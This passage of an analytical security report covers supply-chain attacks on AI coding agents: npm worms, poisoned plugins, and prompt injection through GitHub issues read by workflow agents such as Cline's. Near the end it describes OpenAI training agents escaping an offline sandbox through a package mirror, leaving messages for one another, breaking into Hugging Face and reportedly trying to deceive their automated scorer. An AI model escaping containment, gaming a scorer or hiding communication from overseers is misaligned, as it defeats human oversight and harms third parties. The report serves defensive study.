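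Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counted more than 500 compromised packages across three incidents, including Nx, by the end of October. Socket reported 834 in the November wave alone. Neither figure measures how many machines ran the code.

On each machine, the worms had the permissions of the account that ran the installer. They also stole valid credentials, which gave them the maintainer's right to publish to the registry.

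Gooding (2026) notes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that some of the releases even had valid provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package from which source. The records were accurate because the attackers had used compromised accounts to publish through the projects' legitimate pipelines. Such a record can expose a package uploaded by another route, but it cannot show that the person who started the build was entitled to do so.

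#### Configuration files that start programs

Miasma, a successor that spread in June 2026, could run without any installation. Its operators added files to software projects on GitHub. SafeDep, another company that scans packages, puts the number of affected repositories at 121 in *Config Files That Run Code*. One commit that SafeDep examined in detail was labelled as a routine dependency update from an automated account. It added six files, one containing the malware and five that only served to start it.

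Those five were configuration files for ordinary development tools. Across the campaign, SafeDep found such files for seven tools: the code editors VS Code and Cursor, the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. All seven let a project's configuration include a command that runs when someone installs dependencies, runs the tests, opens the folder or starts an agent session, depending on the tool. The malware then searched for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub.

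Most of the tools that act when a user opens a folder first ask whether the user trusts it. SafeDep considers this weak protection because the tools ask only once and developers accept without reading. A developer who wants to read a project's code must often accept the prompt to use the editor normally. Accepting also allows the tool to run any commands in the project's configuration, including commands added in a later update if the tool does not ask again.

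The agent runtime executes commands in a project's configuration file at the start of the session without passing them through the model, so even a model perfectly resistant to prompt injection could not refuse them. Operators often regard reading a project, unlike running it, as safe and check only the commands the model proposes.

Miasma's operators also adapted to defenders' scanners, many of which inspected the part of an npm package where authors declare install scripts. In some waves, Gooding writes, the operators left that part empty and relied on npm to compile certain packages automatically, which it does even when they declare no script. The packages still ran code during installation, but scanners that checked only the declarations missed it.

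### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that provides a common interface for calling many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, using credentials obtained through a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and login keys from the machines it reached. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run an organisation's services.

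PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations were unpinned, meaning that they accepted the newest release without a lock. This assumes that the installation rate is constant all week. The attack took place on a Tuesday, when the normal rate was probably above average, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The number of downloads is also not the number of victims, because a build system may fetch the same package many times a day.

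The two official accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. That figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's more detailed timeline, in which the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine more than an hour after that. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed the library without pinning a version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC might be affected.

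That group included people who had never chosen LiteLLM. According to the notice, agent frameworks and Model Context Protocol servers could have installed it as a dependency. An operator who installed a tool server that afternoon could have exposed every credential on the machine, including those the server needed. Users of the official container image, which packages LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, were safe because its builders had fixed the version of each dependency.

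LiteLLM removed the packages, replaced its credentials and paused releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe plans to isolate the stages of the release pipeline, use short-lived credentials and sign releases so that users can verify them.

PyPI describes the malicious code as running on installation, but LiteLLM's notice says the first version had it in a module of the library itself, which runs when a program loads it. The second version added a file of a type that Python processes each time it starts. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped either version, so where the code was stored matters for later repairs.

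### Installers of agent extensions

Coding agents have their own installers, which let users add plugins from online marketplaces. A plugin bundles instructions, commands and connections to tool servers. In its guidance on Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) notes that every component has all the user's permissions and none runs in a restricted environment. The components can also call one another, so an instruction may invoke a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server. The user consented to the install but never approves these steps individually (Red Hat, 2026).

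#### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to make that consent meaningful by pinning plugins. A reviewer examines one commit (a saved state of the plugin's code), and the marketplace records that commit's identifier. The agent should then install that exact commit, even if the owner later changes the code.

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, while the marketplace's record still appeared correct. The new code would run with the user's permissions, and if automatic updates were on, it would arrive without any action by the user.

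An attacker would first need control of a repository, but AIR Security's earlier research suggests that this is not very hard to get. The company reported that 925 agent skills, a kind of extension, had been open to takeover through the repositories behind them, and that 134,000 agents used those skills. Its claim that Plugin4Shell left "millions of agents vulnerable" describes exposure, not attacks, and the technical point doesn't depend on that number. AIR Security also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has an interest in the flaw seeming large.

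A marketplace can't fully fix the problem, because the agent on the user's machine fetches the pinned code. The agent has to check that what it received matches what it requested. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the first safe versions. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same two version numbers on 6 October.

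#### The altered Claude Code extension

In a second attack on an extension installer, the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, distributed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026. The attack did not require a flaw in the installer. At most 5,000 users received the copies, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

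The attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. The key gave access to stored agent traces, which are records of what coding agents had read and done. A few traces still contained users' or employees' credentials. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to place the altered extension in the cache from which the marketplace served its users. Open VSX, the public registry that supplied the marketplace, never held the malicious copies, and Anthropic had not published them.

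The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that one necessary step failed on most machines because it required administrator rights, and the extension had only the rights of the user who had started the editor. The step could have succeeded if someone had started Cursor as an administrator, which is unusual. Even where the step failed, the extension added the attacker's login key and sent out details of the machine.

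Cursor took the whole marketplace offline, checked that the other extensions were authentic, rebuilt the store and replaced the credentials used across its internal systems. Affected users had to do more than uninstall the extension, because it had installed separate scripts that continued to run.

### Confused deputies and Trojan horses

Most of these cases are plain Trojan horses, which are programs that someone runs for their advertised purpose but that also use that person's permissions for the author's own purpose. A developer who installed Nx was entitled to install it, and npm installed it as requested. The script then read the developer's files directly, without needing another program to do so.

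In this case, npm was not a confused deputy, even though the package's publisher had in effect asked it to start a program under the developer's account and had no right to the developer's files. Until July 2026, npm's rules let every package that a user installed run its scripts, so the publisher was entitled to have the script started. Stealing the files was a separate act by the script. If npm ran a script today that the user had not approved, it would be a confused deputy, because the publisher would no longer be entitled to have it run.

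Plugin4Shell meets the test more clearly. The owner of a plugin's repository was entitled only to have the reviewed commit installed, but the agent used its authority over the user's machine to install something else that the owner chose. The agent was a confused deputy with an identifiable bug, like the converter with the badly written folder check.

Miasma's configuration files fall between the two. The tools' rules permitted the commands, and in most cases the user had accepted a prompt. But the user had asked to open a project, and the author of a file in it used that request to start a program on the user's machine. If the prompt did not make clear that accepting it would run commands, the tool let that author do more than the user had agreed to. In that case the tool acted as a confused deputy when it launched the malware, which from then on was an ordinary Trojan horse.

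| Case | What the victim wanted | Authority the attacker used | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | A build tool | A stolen publishing token, then the victim's account | Theft, then Trojan horse |
| Shai-Hulud | Various packages | Maintainers' publishing rights, then each victim's account | Theft, then Trojan horse |
| Miasma's configuration files | To open or work on a project | The victim's account, through an editor, agent or package manager | Arguably a confused deputy at launch, then Trojan horse |
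| LiteLLM | A library, or something that depends on it | Stolen publishing credentials, then the installing account | Theft, then Trojan horse |
| Plugin4Shell (a disclosed flaw) | A reviewed version of a plugin | The agent's power to install code for the user | Confused deputy, then Trojan horse |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | Anthropic's extension | A stolen marketplace credential, then the victim's account | Theft, then Trojan horse |

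The classification affects which fixes can work. Forwarding the requester's identity, as MITRE recommends for its hardware example, would not have helped the victims of the Nx or LiteLLM compromises, because a legitimate user had requested the intended package by its correct name. The victims' protection depended on whether the new code ran, how soon it ran and what it could access.

### What npm 12 changed

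npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, addresses the first of these. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, announced three new defaults:

- **Install scripts.** npm no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them. The rule extends to the automatic compilation that Miasma exploited.
- **Git dependencies.** npm no longer fetches packages directly from Git repositories without permission. Such a package could previously replace the Git program that npm used, and so run code even for users who had switched install scripts off.
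- **Remote addresses.** npm no longer fetches packages from arbitrary web addresses without permission.

The last two apply to both direct and indirect dependencies. Without them, a package from the registry could have directed npm to code that was never in the registry.

Approvals go into a list in the project's main configuration file. By default, according to npm's documentation, each entry covers one version of one package, so an update needs a new approval. A user can instead approve every future version of a package, or use a single command to approve everything pending. A recorded refusal overrides both.

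npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and reports the installation as successful, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting intended for build systems. This kept most existing projects working, but it can delay a failure. If the skipped script would have compiled a component, the program breaks only when it tries to load that component. Gooding lists several popular packages that need approval for this reason, including the image library sharp and the browser-automation tools Playwright and Puppeteer.

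npm was late to this change. pnpm, an alternative package manager that uses the same registry, had already blocked dependencies' scripts by default in version 10. In version 11 it added a rule that npm 12's three defaults do not include, a minimum age of 24 hours before it will install a new release. The two measures stop different things. Blocking scripts prevents code from running during installation, however old the package is. A minimum age keeps out all the code in a new release, including code that would run later, provided that someone discovers the problem in time.

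Waiting a day before installing new releases would often have been enough in these incidents. npm removed the malicious Nx versions after about four hours, and PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's after two and a half. PyPI now recommends a similar delay, with three days as its example, and the Python installers uv and pip have added settings for it. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that identifies updates a project needs at once. It relies on other people to install new releases early or inspect them, because otherwise a malicious package would still reach its first victims, only a day later.

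### What the new defaults leave open

If a project has approved all future versions of a package and an attacker takes over its maintainer's account, the attacker's malicious script will run without further approval. Approving each version separately is safer, but the user must then judge each new script. Gooding notes that npm's tool for reviewing pending scripts shows the command each would run, but not whether that command reads passwords or contacts the network. A contributor has proposed a fuller report that would also show whether a script had changed since the last approval.

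The defaults also don't affect code that runs when a program loads the package. This gap mattered less when a developer might install a library hours before using it. An agent typically installs a library and immediately runs something with it, often the project's tests, under the same account. Moving malicious code from the install script into the library itself may therefore delay an attack by only a few seconds. Blocking install scripts also removes little of the risk from commands that download a package and immediately run its main program, a common way to start a tool server.

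The rule covers dependencies, so it also does not apply to the project's own files. Miasma's configuration files belonged to the projects themselves, and npm does not control the commands that an editor or coding agent runs when it opens a folder.

The hardest gap for agents is that an agent may be able to approve install scripts itself. npm's documentation describes approval as an ordinary command that edits an ordinary file, so access to the command line and the project folder is normally enough. The delayed failures also give the agent a reason to approve scripts. If it installs an image library, finds that the library doesn't load and reads npm's warning, it will see that approving the script is the documented fix. Approving every script at once is even quicker. This can happen without anyone deceiving the agent, and the resulting entry in the file looks the same as one a person made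 after careful review.

An agent's ability to approve scripts is a weakness in the arrangement but not yet a documented cause of harm, since none of the incidents from Nx to Cursor depended on it. The weakness follows from the difference between a tool exposure list and per-call authorization. npm 12 checks whether the project has approved a script, but not whether the approval came from the principal entitled to give it. An operator can add that check by keeping the approval list where the agent's account cannot write and having the installer refuse approvals from anywhere else, so that the agent can request an approval but not grant one.

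## Incident reports on build systems and package mirrors

A malicious package gets the permissions of the account that installs it. A build system's account may have permission to publish the project's next release, and strangers can often start the build.

A build runner is a machine, usually a temporary one in the cloud, that compiles, tests or releases software automatically. On GitHub, maintainers describe these jobs in workflows, which are files that list the commands to run and the events that start them. Maintainers control some of these events, such as a nightly timer, but almost anyone with an account can trigger others by opening an issue (a bug report or request), commenting on one, or submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

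When a stranger proposes a change to a project, the job that tests it may hold tokens for publishing packages, keys to cloud services and permission to change the project's repository. The stranger has none of these, so the runner that executes the job is a privileged helper. Projects accept this because they want to know whether the change passes the tests before anyone spends time reading it.

### How outsiders reach privileged jobs

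GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary jobs that test pull requests from an outsider's fork. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that jobs started by issues, comments or discussions can use the project's secrets. Jobs started by the pull_request_target trigger can also use them, because this trigger responds to an outsider's pull request but runs with the main project's permissions. GitHub announced that it would block this trigger by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026.

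Jobs can also affect one another through a cache of dependencies saved to speed up the next run. Until mid-2026, a job with few permissions could leave files in a cache that a release job later loaded and ran. As in Rajani and colleagues' examples where the caller controls only a value, capabilities alone would not prevent this, but tracking the files' provenance would.

### When a language model reads the issue

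A conventional workflow runs the same commands whatever an issue contains. If the workflow is carefully written, a stranger's text can influence little more than which label the issue gets. When a language model reads the issue, the text can influence which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. The stranger can then exploit the workflow even if its code has no mistakes, provided the model follows instructions in the text.

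Wiz found Anthropic's Claude Code component in more than 12,000 public workflows and Google's Gemini CLI component in more than 1,000. By default, Anthropic's component and OpenAI's equivalent run only for people or programs with write access to the repository. This default is sensible because someone who can already change the code gains much less by misleading the agent. Google's component has no such check and leaves access control to whoever writes the workflow. Projects may also turn the check off, because an agent that sorts incoming issues is of little use if it ignores issues from people without write access.

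Wiz also found what it describes as a confused deputy flaw that let outsiders bypass the check. Some projects let Dependabot, GitHub's automated account for updating dependencies, start their AI workflows. An outsider could trigger Dependabot in a way that made it appear to have started the workflow, and the check looked only at the account's name. OpenAI responded by removing Dependabot from the accounts its component trusts and letting maintainers choose permitted bots more precisely. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that permitted bots do not need write access, leaving the decision to the workflow's author.

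### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose maintainers announced its five-millionth installation in early 2026. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

The issue agent's workflow could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version, and that workflow held publishing credentials for npm and two editor extension marketplaces. Anyone who misled the issue agent could therefore influence what the nightly job ran and, through that job, publish Cline, even though the agent itself had no permission to publish.

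In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly releases were as powerful as those for normal releases. The two extension marketplaces tied each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and the nightly and normal versions of Cline's command-line tool shared one npm package. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name and identity, so that an attacker could not use a stolen nightly token to replace the version most people used.

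Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After five weeks without a substantive reply, he published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the npm page they used to check had not listed the exposed one.

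On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only substantive change was an added install script that put OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The version was available for about eight hours. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that roughly 4,000 systems were affected.

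Cline describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But people who had chosen one agent also received another they had not asked for, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole their passwords.

#### Was the AI agent the way in?

The published evidence does not establish whether the attacker got in through the issue agent. Cline's statement describes the vulnerability and then the use of the token, without showing that one led to the other. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache. He called the issue agent the most obvious route but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

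Later accounts differ in how firmly they make the connection. The Next Web presents it as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent, a hedge that fits the evidence better. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the formal advisory, attributes the release to a compromised token.

If the attacker did use the agent, the agent and the nightly job would both have been confused deputies. The agent would have used the runner for the attacker, who had no right to run commands there, and the nightly job would then have used its own access for them. The release did not involve a confused deputy, because the attacker presented a stolen token directly to npm.

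#### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI issue workflows and said any future ones would be read-only, with no shell access. It stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, as Nx had done in 2025. Staff now test whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

Cline had first told Khan that its maintainers' approval of production releases had reduced the exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and npm did not require it from anyone with a valid token, so the arrangement lacked complete mediation.

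### The warnings of late 2025

Cline's maintainers adopted an arrangement that was already a known mistake. On 4 December, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered a study in which the security company Aikido described workflows that put strangers' text into a model's prompt while giving the agent privileged tools. In Aikido's own account, *PromptPwnd*, Daelman warned specifically against the setting that let any user start Anthropic's component. Cline turned that setting on about two weeks later.

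Aikido's main example was the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted issues. The agent could run only a short list of commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The job also held a key for the model, a cloud access token and a GitHub token. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido showed that a malicious issue could make the agent publish secrets in the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

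Unlike Cline's agent, this one did not have unrestricted shell access, and its tool exposure list was close to what an issue sorter needs. The harm came from a permitted command with an improper argument. A shorter list would have helped only if it removed the agent's ability to write to issues, which was part of its task. Keeping the secrets out of the job, or checking each edit's contents before posting it, would have dealt with the problem more directly.

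Daelman reports that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, meaning that Aikido found the vulnerable arrangement there, not that anyone had attacked it. He says that only some of the workflows had confirmed routes to exploitation and that some required a collaborator's permissions. Aikido sells a scanner for such problems, but it also released free detection rules that others can use to check its findings.

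In June 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's component itself. The Next Web reports that one variant exploited the delay between the workflow starting and Claude reading the issue that triggered it. The workflow started because a trusted user had written the issue, and that check was correct at the time, but the text could change before Claude read it, so the agent might act on someone else's words. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on the result of an earlier check applies to text as well as to permissions.

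### How trusted publishing works

Anyone who obtains a copy of a stored token can publish with it. Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, replaces the token with a check on where the request came from. The maintainer registers with npm the repository's owner and name, the filename of the release workflow, and the name of its environment, a group of deployment settings (GitHub, 2025).

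When the workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed statement of its identity. npm compares this with the registered details and, if they match, returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). The project has no permanent token to leak or forget to revoke. The attacker in the Cline case, who published eight days after the disclosure, could not have done so with a credential that lasted minutes.

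The method does not verify that the code running in the job is the project's own. In May 2026, attackers exploited this gap at TanStack, which makes widely used JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, explains that an outsider's pull request ran with the main project's permissions and placed malicious files in a cache. The release job loaded those files, and the code in them used the job's identity to publish on npm. SLSA calls the identity token "ambient", which matches Miller and colleagues' use of the word because the job's identity was available to any code in the job.

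GitHub closed the route through the cache in June 2026. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) explains that jobs from less trusted triggers can now read the shared cache but not write to it. This is a coarse form of the provenance rule that Rajani and colleagues proved effective, because it stops less trusted code from supplying what more trusted code will run. GitHub does not have to decide whether any particular file is malicious.

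On 1 June, attackers used a different gap to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's packages with the Miasma worm inside. They had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to run a counterfeit release workflow from temporary branches (side copies of the code). npm checked the workflow's filename but did not require it to run from the main branch, where Red Hat had its protections. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* highlights that every control passed, including the signed provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance that September.

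These cases have led some to doubt that automated publishing is the safest choice. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends that small teams with security-critical libraries publish from a maintainer's own machine with a strong personal login. It considers this more predictable and easier to audit than a build system, though slower for large teams. The blog Adventures in Nodeland, whose author was targeted in a campaign to trick well-known maintainers, argues that trusted publishing verifies who published a package but not whether they meant to. A personal login has a similar weakness if an attacker controls the maintainer's machine.

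### The naming flaw of October 2026

npm had been identifying repositories by name, and on GitHub a name can change hands. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, someone else could register the old name. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well, and included it in the job's identity statement, but npm did not check the number until the repository had published a package for the first time. Before then, whoever took over an abandoned name could publish as though they were the original project.

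Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages that together have over a million downloads a month. Zorz notes that this averages only several hundred downloads a month per package. Bloom demonstrated the takeover with packages and repositories that it controlled. GitHub retires the names of some busy repositories, but Bloom told Zorz that it counted only names that someone could claim.

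npm was a confused deputy here. It used its authority over a package for someone who was not entitled to publish it, because the requester had acquired the right name. Hardy's compiler also relied on a name, but in that case the name designated the file to be changed, whereas here it designated the person allowed to change it. Unlike the compiler, npm had an identifiable bug and the information it needed to avoid it.

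In April 2026, months before the npm flaw became public, GitHub (2026) warned of the general danger that a new owner of a recycled name could gain access to cloud services that still trusted the previous owner. It announced that, for repositories created after 18 June, the part of the identity statement that cloud services normally check would include permanent numbers. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October.

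A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish successfully. The first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. A maintainer who later switches repositories must start again, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub's statement to Zorz did not make clear whether packages that had published before the change received the same protection. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

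npm also stopped accepting identities from jobs that begin with an issue comment, as it already did for pull_request_target. This rule goes further than the repair to the naming flaw, because it considers what caused the job as well as which job is asking. *Proof-of-Continuity* argued that some such information is necessary to prevent confused deputies. Knowing the first cause would not have been enough at TanStack, however, where the release job had started properly and loaded an outsider's files later.

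Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom based the estimate on dozens of organisations it monitors, which may not be typical. It also blocked one customer's agent from installing a package exposed by the flaw. This confirms that agents encounter such packages, though attackers may not have altered this one.

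### OpenAI's package mirror

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the helper was a package mirror, an internal service that fetches and stores packages so that other machines do not need to contact public registries. OpenAI used the mirror to supply software to AI agents during training and testing. Some of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment meant to have no internet access, but they could reach the mirror, which was connected to the internet. The agents gained internet access through it and then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

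#### The shared credential

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many of its research workloads shared a credential for the mirror by design. The credential could show that a request came from an authorized workload, but not which workload sent it. If the mirror relied on it, a rule could not allow a package for one test and refuse it for another. Responders also could not revoke the credential for one agent without affecting the rest.

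A principal is the unit of accountability, so workloads that share a credential count as one principal and are accountable only as a group. This is a design fault even if the mirror's software has no flaws. The shared credential also connected tests that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. From May, agents in different runs left messages for one another on the mirror. OpenAI states that they used the credential they had and did not exploit a vulnerability. Giving each run its own credential, limited to fetching the packages it needed, would have followed the principle of least privilege and left a clearer record.

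#### The confused deputy and the software flaws

The mirror was allowed to use its internet access to fetch packages for the agents. It became a confused deputy when it gave them wider access that they had no right to. The arrangement created this risk before anyone found a flaw in the software, because keeping the agents offline depended entirely on the mirror distinguishing proper requests from improper ones.

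The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software, and in an earlier episode in late June they gained administrator control of the mirror. They could then decide what it did, so it was no longer a deputy misapplying its normal function. The software's developer can fix such flaws, but OpenAI had to decide whether offline workloads should have been able to reach an online service.

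#### The repairs

OpenAI made its first repairs on 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity had made the mirror unavailable. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the mirror it knew were vulnerable and restricted the requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July. Removing the credential had corrected a real fault, but the mirror still connected the two networks, and within days agents had found another flaw, reached the internet and found a new way to exchange messages.

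After connecting the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, OpenAI initially denied these workloads all outbound network access. It blocked the mirror and later removed it from that research environment entirely. Its longer-term plan includes:

- **No indirect access.** Technical controls prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another service. Where a task needs online material, they may use only a service that supplies stored copies.
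- **Two layers of isolation.** One set of network controls surrounds each workload and an independent set surrounds the wider cluster, so that a failure in one does not open both.
- **Protected boundaries.** A workload or a compromised service should not be able to change the network rules that confine it.
- **Restricted helpers.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such workloads can still reach.

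The first of these limits authority as well as permission, but it is hard to enforce because OpenAI has to know about every service that could provide such a connection. The company is developing automated tests to check that the restrictions hold.

OpenAI is also changing how it responds to warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is based on a known incident, so it does not show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

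### What incident reports can and cannot establish

An incident report can prove that an attack path exists outside a laboratory. Cline's own account of its February 2026 incident shows that a project may not notice an unauthorized release at once, and that a credential may still work after its owner has said it was revoked. Reports can also quantify some of the damage. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

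Even with good records, investigators find causes and motives harder to establish. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tests. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how to deceive the automated scorer. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that their review covered only 7 to 13 July. In each account the agents got out through the mirror, so the disagreement about motive matters more for training the agents than for repairing the network.

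We cannot estimate how common such incidents are from these reports, because they contain neither a count of cases nor a count of the systems where one could have occurred. Wiz's figure of 12,000 workflows covers one component in public repositories only, and most of those workflows may use the safer defaults. Bloom's 1,500 packages and Aikido's five companies are counts of exposure, so they should not be added to the number of attacks.

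The attacks that become public are not a random sample either. Cline acted on its vulnerability only after Khan published it, and OpenAI learned of its agents' intrusion after Hugging Face disclosed the damage. An attacker who copies a credential may leave nothing to report. But security companies have a commercial reason to publicize the flaws they find, and one striking case can produce dozens of articles. A growing number of reports could therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or more interest in AI agents.

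## Vulnerability reports on file converters and tool servers

Most of the reports on build systems began with an attack, but those on file converters and tool servers more often begin with a researcher who reads the code, shows on a test machine that a request can reach something it should not, and tells the vendor. These reports can identify the missing check but rarely establish whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

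### How a converter misuses its permissions

Language models work mostly on text, but companies keep much of their information in PDFs, emails and slides. A converter extracts the text, often so another program can store it for an agent to search. A request may give the converter a file name, a web address or a document, and a document may refer to more files and addresses. The converter opens all of these with its own file and network permissions, as Hardy's compiler did with the debugging file. The person who chose a name or address may only have written a document that someone else converted.

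The error has two common forms. In path traversal, a program is supposed to work inside one folder but accepts a file name that leads outside it. The requester can then read or overwrite files elsewhere, depending on what the program does. In server-side request forgery, the requester chooses an address for a server to contact, and the server can reach places the requester can't, such as a company's internal services. Those services often accept any request from inside the network, which is another case of ambient authority.

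Rajani and colleagues would class both as attacks by explicit designation, which capabilities prevent. Uploading a document is close to handing over a capability, because the converter receives the contents directly. The vulnerability arises when the converter follows references inside the document.

Pandoc has an option that cuts off this access. With some output formats, the option also keeps images out of the converted document, because Pandoc would have to read the image files to include them. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, researchers at Wiz found attackers exploiting request forgery in Pandoc. The researchers had looked for programs making unusual requests to the metadata service, which supplies a cloud machine's credentials to software running on it.

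### MarkItDown

MarkItDown is a Microsoft program that converts documents to Markdown, a simple text format. Its tool server gives agents one tool, which takes an address and returns the contents as Markdown. The address may point to a website or to a file on the server's machine, according to the project documentation reproduced in Glama's *MarkItDown-MCP*.

In January 2026, the security company BlueRock reported that the server did not restrict which addresses it would open. A caller could use it to read any file the server's account could read and contact any service its machine could reach. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* explains that on an Amazon cloud machine with the older version of the metadata service, a caller could obtain the machine's credentials. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* points out that the damage would depend on those credentials' permissions.

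A Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario posed no significant risk to customers because it required using the feature outside its intended design. Another company had already raised the file-reading problem on 8 December 2025. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* quotes Microsoft's reply that the behaviour was "working as designed" and that MarkItDown had only the privileges of the user who started it.

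The recommended fixes therefore concern the deployment environment rather than the code. BlueRock suggests Amazon's newer metadata service, which resists forged requests better but protects only that service. Bishop Fox advises operators to keep the default of accepting connections only from programs on the same machine, since the server cannot authenticate its callers.

### Document-parsing libraries

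Unstructured is a library that prepares documents for AI systems. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, examines how the library handled saved Outlook emails. To process an attachment, the library wrote it to a temporary folder under the name given in the email, without checking that the resulting location was inside that folder. The sender could therefore place a file anywhere the library's process had permission to write.

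This case is the most similar to the loss of Tymshare's billing records, but the consequences could be worse. The sender could take control of the machine by overwriting a startup script or the list of accepted login keys. They could do this without an account on the machine, as long as they could get an email into the collection that the library was processing.

Unstructured.io, the company behind the library, released a corrected version, 0.18.18, nine days after Attias reported the flaw on 29 October 2025. It wanted large customers with their own installations to upgrade first, so it did not publish the details until 3 February 2026, after Attias had set a date for publishing them independently. For almost three months, other users had no public warning that the update was urgent. Some may not have known that they used Unstructured, because their programs called it through popular frameworks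 such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. Attias writes that 87% of Fortune 1000 companies rely on the library, but that figure does not count vulnerable installations.

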